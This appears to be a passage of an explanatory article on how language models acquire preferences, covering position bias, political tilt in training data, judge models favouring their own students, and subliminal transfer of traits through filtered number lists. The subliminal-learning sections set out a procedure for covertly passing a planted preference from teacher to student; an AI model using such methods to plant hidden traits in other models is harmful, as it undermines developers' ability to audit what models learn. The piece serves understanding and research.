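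No published study seems to do this for a preference. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) is related, but it examines the concepts that models learn. It compares a transformer, the architecture of most language models, with a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The two route information differently, but the study concludes that the training data constrain the concepts both can represent. Researchers have learned more by studying one possible cause at a time.

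### How architecture can favour a position

In a transformer, **attention** lets each token draw information from other tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Most language models use **causal attention**, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that more tokens can therefore draw on an early token than on a late one. This advantage grows with each layer, because later tokens also receive the early token's content indirectly, through tokens in between that have already absorbed some of it.

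*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with only causal attention and bounded weights, the first token's share of the influence on every later token approaches 100% as layers are added. In practice, transformers also add each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps some of its own content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this step and finds that the first token does not necessarily dominate. Instead, influence is often U-shaped, weakest in the middle of the text.

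A three-token text can show both results. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. The table gives each token's share of the influence on the last token.

| Token | One layer | Three layers | Three layers, if each token keeps half its own content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 79% | 45% |
| Middle | 33% | 18% | 25% |
| Last | 33% | 4% | 30% |

**Position encoding**, which gives the network information about word order, can push in the opposite direction. One kind reduces a token's attention score by a fixed amount *m* for each step of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that at depth *t*, the influence of a token *x* steps back is then roughly proportional to

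C(*t* + *x*, *x*) · e^(−*mx*),

where C(*t* + *x*, *x*) counts the paths by which its content can arrive. This peaks at about *x* = *t* / (e^*m* − 1). At a depth of 10, the peak is about 15 tokens back if *m* is 0.5 and 6 tokens back if *m* is 1. More layers therefore favour earlier tokens, and a stronger penalty favours recent ones. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

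Wu and colleagues tested for position bias in small attention-only networks. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to label a ninth, whose class matched at least one of the eight. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. In the test, the same item appeared in two positions, but only one copy had the correct label. Networks were more accurate when the correctly labelled copy came earlier, and the gap grew with network depth under every positional encoding tested.

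Networks with causal attention and no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning when they were trained on data in which the answer was always at the beginning or the end. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst when the answer was in the middle. This U-shaped pattern did not appear when the training data had no position bias, so even this bias depends on the data as well as the architecture.

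### Why this doesn't explain a taste for a country

These effects depend on where an option appears. If a question lists France before Chad, causal attention may give France an advantage, but reversing the order gives Chad the same advantage. A preference for France that remains after averaging over both orders needs another explanation.

A network's starting weights are random, so before training it is as likely to favour Chad's name as France's. Training makes one preference more likely than the other because the text uses the two names differently. Architecture could still affect how much a model learns from rare mentions of Chad, and a tokenizer could split one country's name into more pieces than another's. But neither would lead a model to favour one country over another on bread or intelligence without text that links those subjects to countries.

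The theory also only partly explains measured order effects. It describes how much influence a token has, but the model doesn't necessarily choose the token with more influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually picked the first of two names but showed almost no order effect on cities, a difference that a fixed architecture alone can't explain.

### Political content in training data

The most direct way to look for the source of a preference is to examine the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, which is public and doesn't overlap between models. They sampled English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

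| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3 instruction training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

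Most documents are neutral, so if the classifier wrongly labelled just 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as political, they would make up almost a third of all the documents labelled political. But Ceron and colleagues found the same left tilt without the classifier, by counting articles from news outlets with a known leaning.

One comparison of training data with models used 239 statements from European voting advice websites on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. It drew on 2,160 answers to each statement, collected with different wordings, including negated ones. Each issue's score in the training data was (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy.

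Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before post-training and reached 0.96 after instruction training. For Pythia it was 0.66, with an interval that included zero, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

These correlations don't show that a model got its stances from its own pretraining data. The pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model should match the other datasets almost as well as its own. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the second dataset must be between 0.77 and 0.99. Eight issues are too few to distinguish such similar datasets. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

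The similarity between datasets could help explain why models from so many developers lean left, but it can't explain why they differ. Differences between languages may be more informative. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compiled 118 million articles from state media and found that they make up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur. State media in Chinese-language training text might similarly explain why Kimi K2 Thinking repeated more government narratives in Chinese than in English. A count of articles can't confirm this, because developers filter their data and later training can change a model's answers.

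### Changing the training text

An experiment can show that training text causes a preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on answers to US opinion surveys. They kept only questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

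A model's agreement with the first group is *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which it gives the first and second group's answer. Across the 11 versions, this figure rose with the first group's share of the training answers, and it did so for all three base models.

When one group supplied most of the answers, the models also exaggerated the imbalance, agreeing with that group more often than its share of the data would suggest. This happened with all five sequences of post-training methods, and it persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed in general training data. Letting the models reason before answering kept their agreement close to the group's share.

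The training included reworded versions of the questions in that test. Agreement also moved towards the majority group on new questions, so the models had learned something broader than a list of answers. The shift was smaller on these questions, though, and agreement changed little once that group's share passed about 70%.

This is strong evidence that training text can create a preference. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, where political opinions are a small part of a far larger body of text. A two-to-one imbalance in pretraining data might have a much weaker effect than the same imbalance in a dataset made entirely of survey answers.

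### Judges and the models they helped to train

Developers often train one model (the **student**) on text written by another (the **teacher**). The student can then pick up its teacher's style, and a judge related to the teacher may favour the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained copies of two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

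Let *w*(*i*, *j*) be how often judge *j* picks the student of teacher *i*. For each of two teachers, Li and colleagues averaged the student's win rates from both judges, then calculated how far its own teacher's rate exceeded that average:

(*w*(*i*, *i*) − average) / average.

The leakage score is the mean of the two results. If each teacher picks its own student 60% of the time, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50 = 20%.

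| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. The score combines two judges, so it can't show whether both are biased. If one judge picked its own student 60% of the time and the other was neutral, the score would still be about 10%. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or may have taught their students similar styles. Either would explain why their score is close to zero.

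Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 19% to 22% when the teacher had learned from the judge's answers. It was 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge was an older model from the same family. Belonging to the same family therefore matters less than a direct link through training data. Training students on the teacher's preferences between answers, instead of on answers the teacher had written, reduced the score to 5.2%.

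Much of the effect seems to come from visible features of the answers. When the test was repeated with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect did not require the judges to recognize their own students' answers, which they identified with about chance accuracy. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

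None of these scores has a human baseline. In a separate test on pairs that people had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly chose its students' answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores on a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

A student can acquire a preference even when the training text has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it **subliminal learning**. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

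1. The researcher gives a teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The student trains on the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt.
4. The researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5 7B, but not when teacher and student had different starting weights.

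A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose the teacher's preference comes from a small change Δ to its parameters. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student with the same starting parameters has the same *J*. If it takes one training step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its parameters move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

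Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with other starting parameters has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student model must share for a preference to pass between them. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in starting weights, training text or the order of that text. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated, under many settings. Control students learned from numbers generated by a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase in those runs.

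| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
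| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require a shared base model, since every row has more successes than chance can explain. But sharing one makes transfer much stronger. The medians leave out every run that failed. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training so long that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

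*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why traits transfer less well between different models. Adding a direction to a model's activations can make it express a trait, and this also makes the model better at predicting text it wrote with that trait. Adding the same direction improves predictions of another model's text much less reliably.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. With the system prompt used in training, the student named wolves in up to 50.4% of replies, compared with 8.9% before training. Without that prompt, the figure at the same setting was 12.9%. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, whereas Tang and colleagues did find it in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Both results may be right,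 since the models differ greatly in size.

### Preferences that cross between families

Other kinds of training data seem to transfer preferences between model families more easily. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite survey opinions answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, which covered arithmetic, general knowledge and sentence completion. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on the answers. In every combination, the students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as the teachers. The arithmetic problems should not touch on politics or morals, though the general-knowledge questions might.

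Tang and colleagues also trained student models on a teacher's token probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This happened partly because the teacher assigns a probability to "bear" even where the text doesn't mention one. Removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer.

A teacher model can shift a student's preferences even when it hasn't been deliberately biased. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), restricted text from an unmodified Qwen2.5 7B substantially shifted the animal and plant preferences of students from other model families. Without a control student trained on the unmodified teacher's text, an experiment could mistake this influence for the effect of a planted preference.

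### Open-weight models with proprietary teachers

Some open-weight models are known to have been trained on other models' outputs. Li and colleagues list Vicuna and Alpaca as models that learned from GPT-4. Bhatia and colleagues showed the effect on values in a controlled experiment, where training Llama and Qwen models on real conversations with GPT-3.5 made them more neutral on immigration. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained smaller models from other families on the outputs of R1, which is also open-weight.

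Training on other models' outputs could make open-weight and proprietary models more alike, and might contribute to their shared preference for long answers and model-written text. No study described here tests this. The most likely route is that a student model copies the style and opinions visible in its teacher's answers. Transfer through unrelated numbers is weak between different base models, and proprietary services rarely provide the full token probabilities needed for transfer by that route.

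Developers have also accused competitors of secretly training on their models' outputs. Similar preferences can't settle such a dispute, because models trained on similar web text may agree even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Training records would be much better evidence. Without them, an investigator could look for an unusual preference that the two models share but other models from the same period lack. Even then, the competitor's model might have picked up the preference from the other model's answers on the public web.
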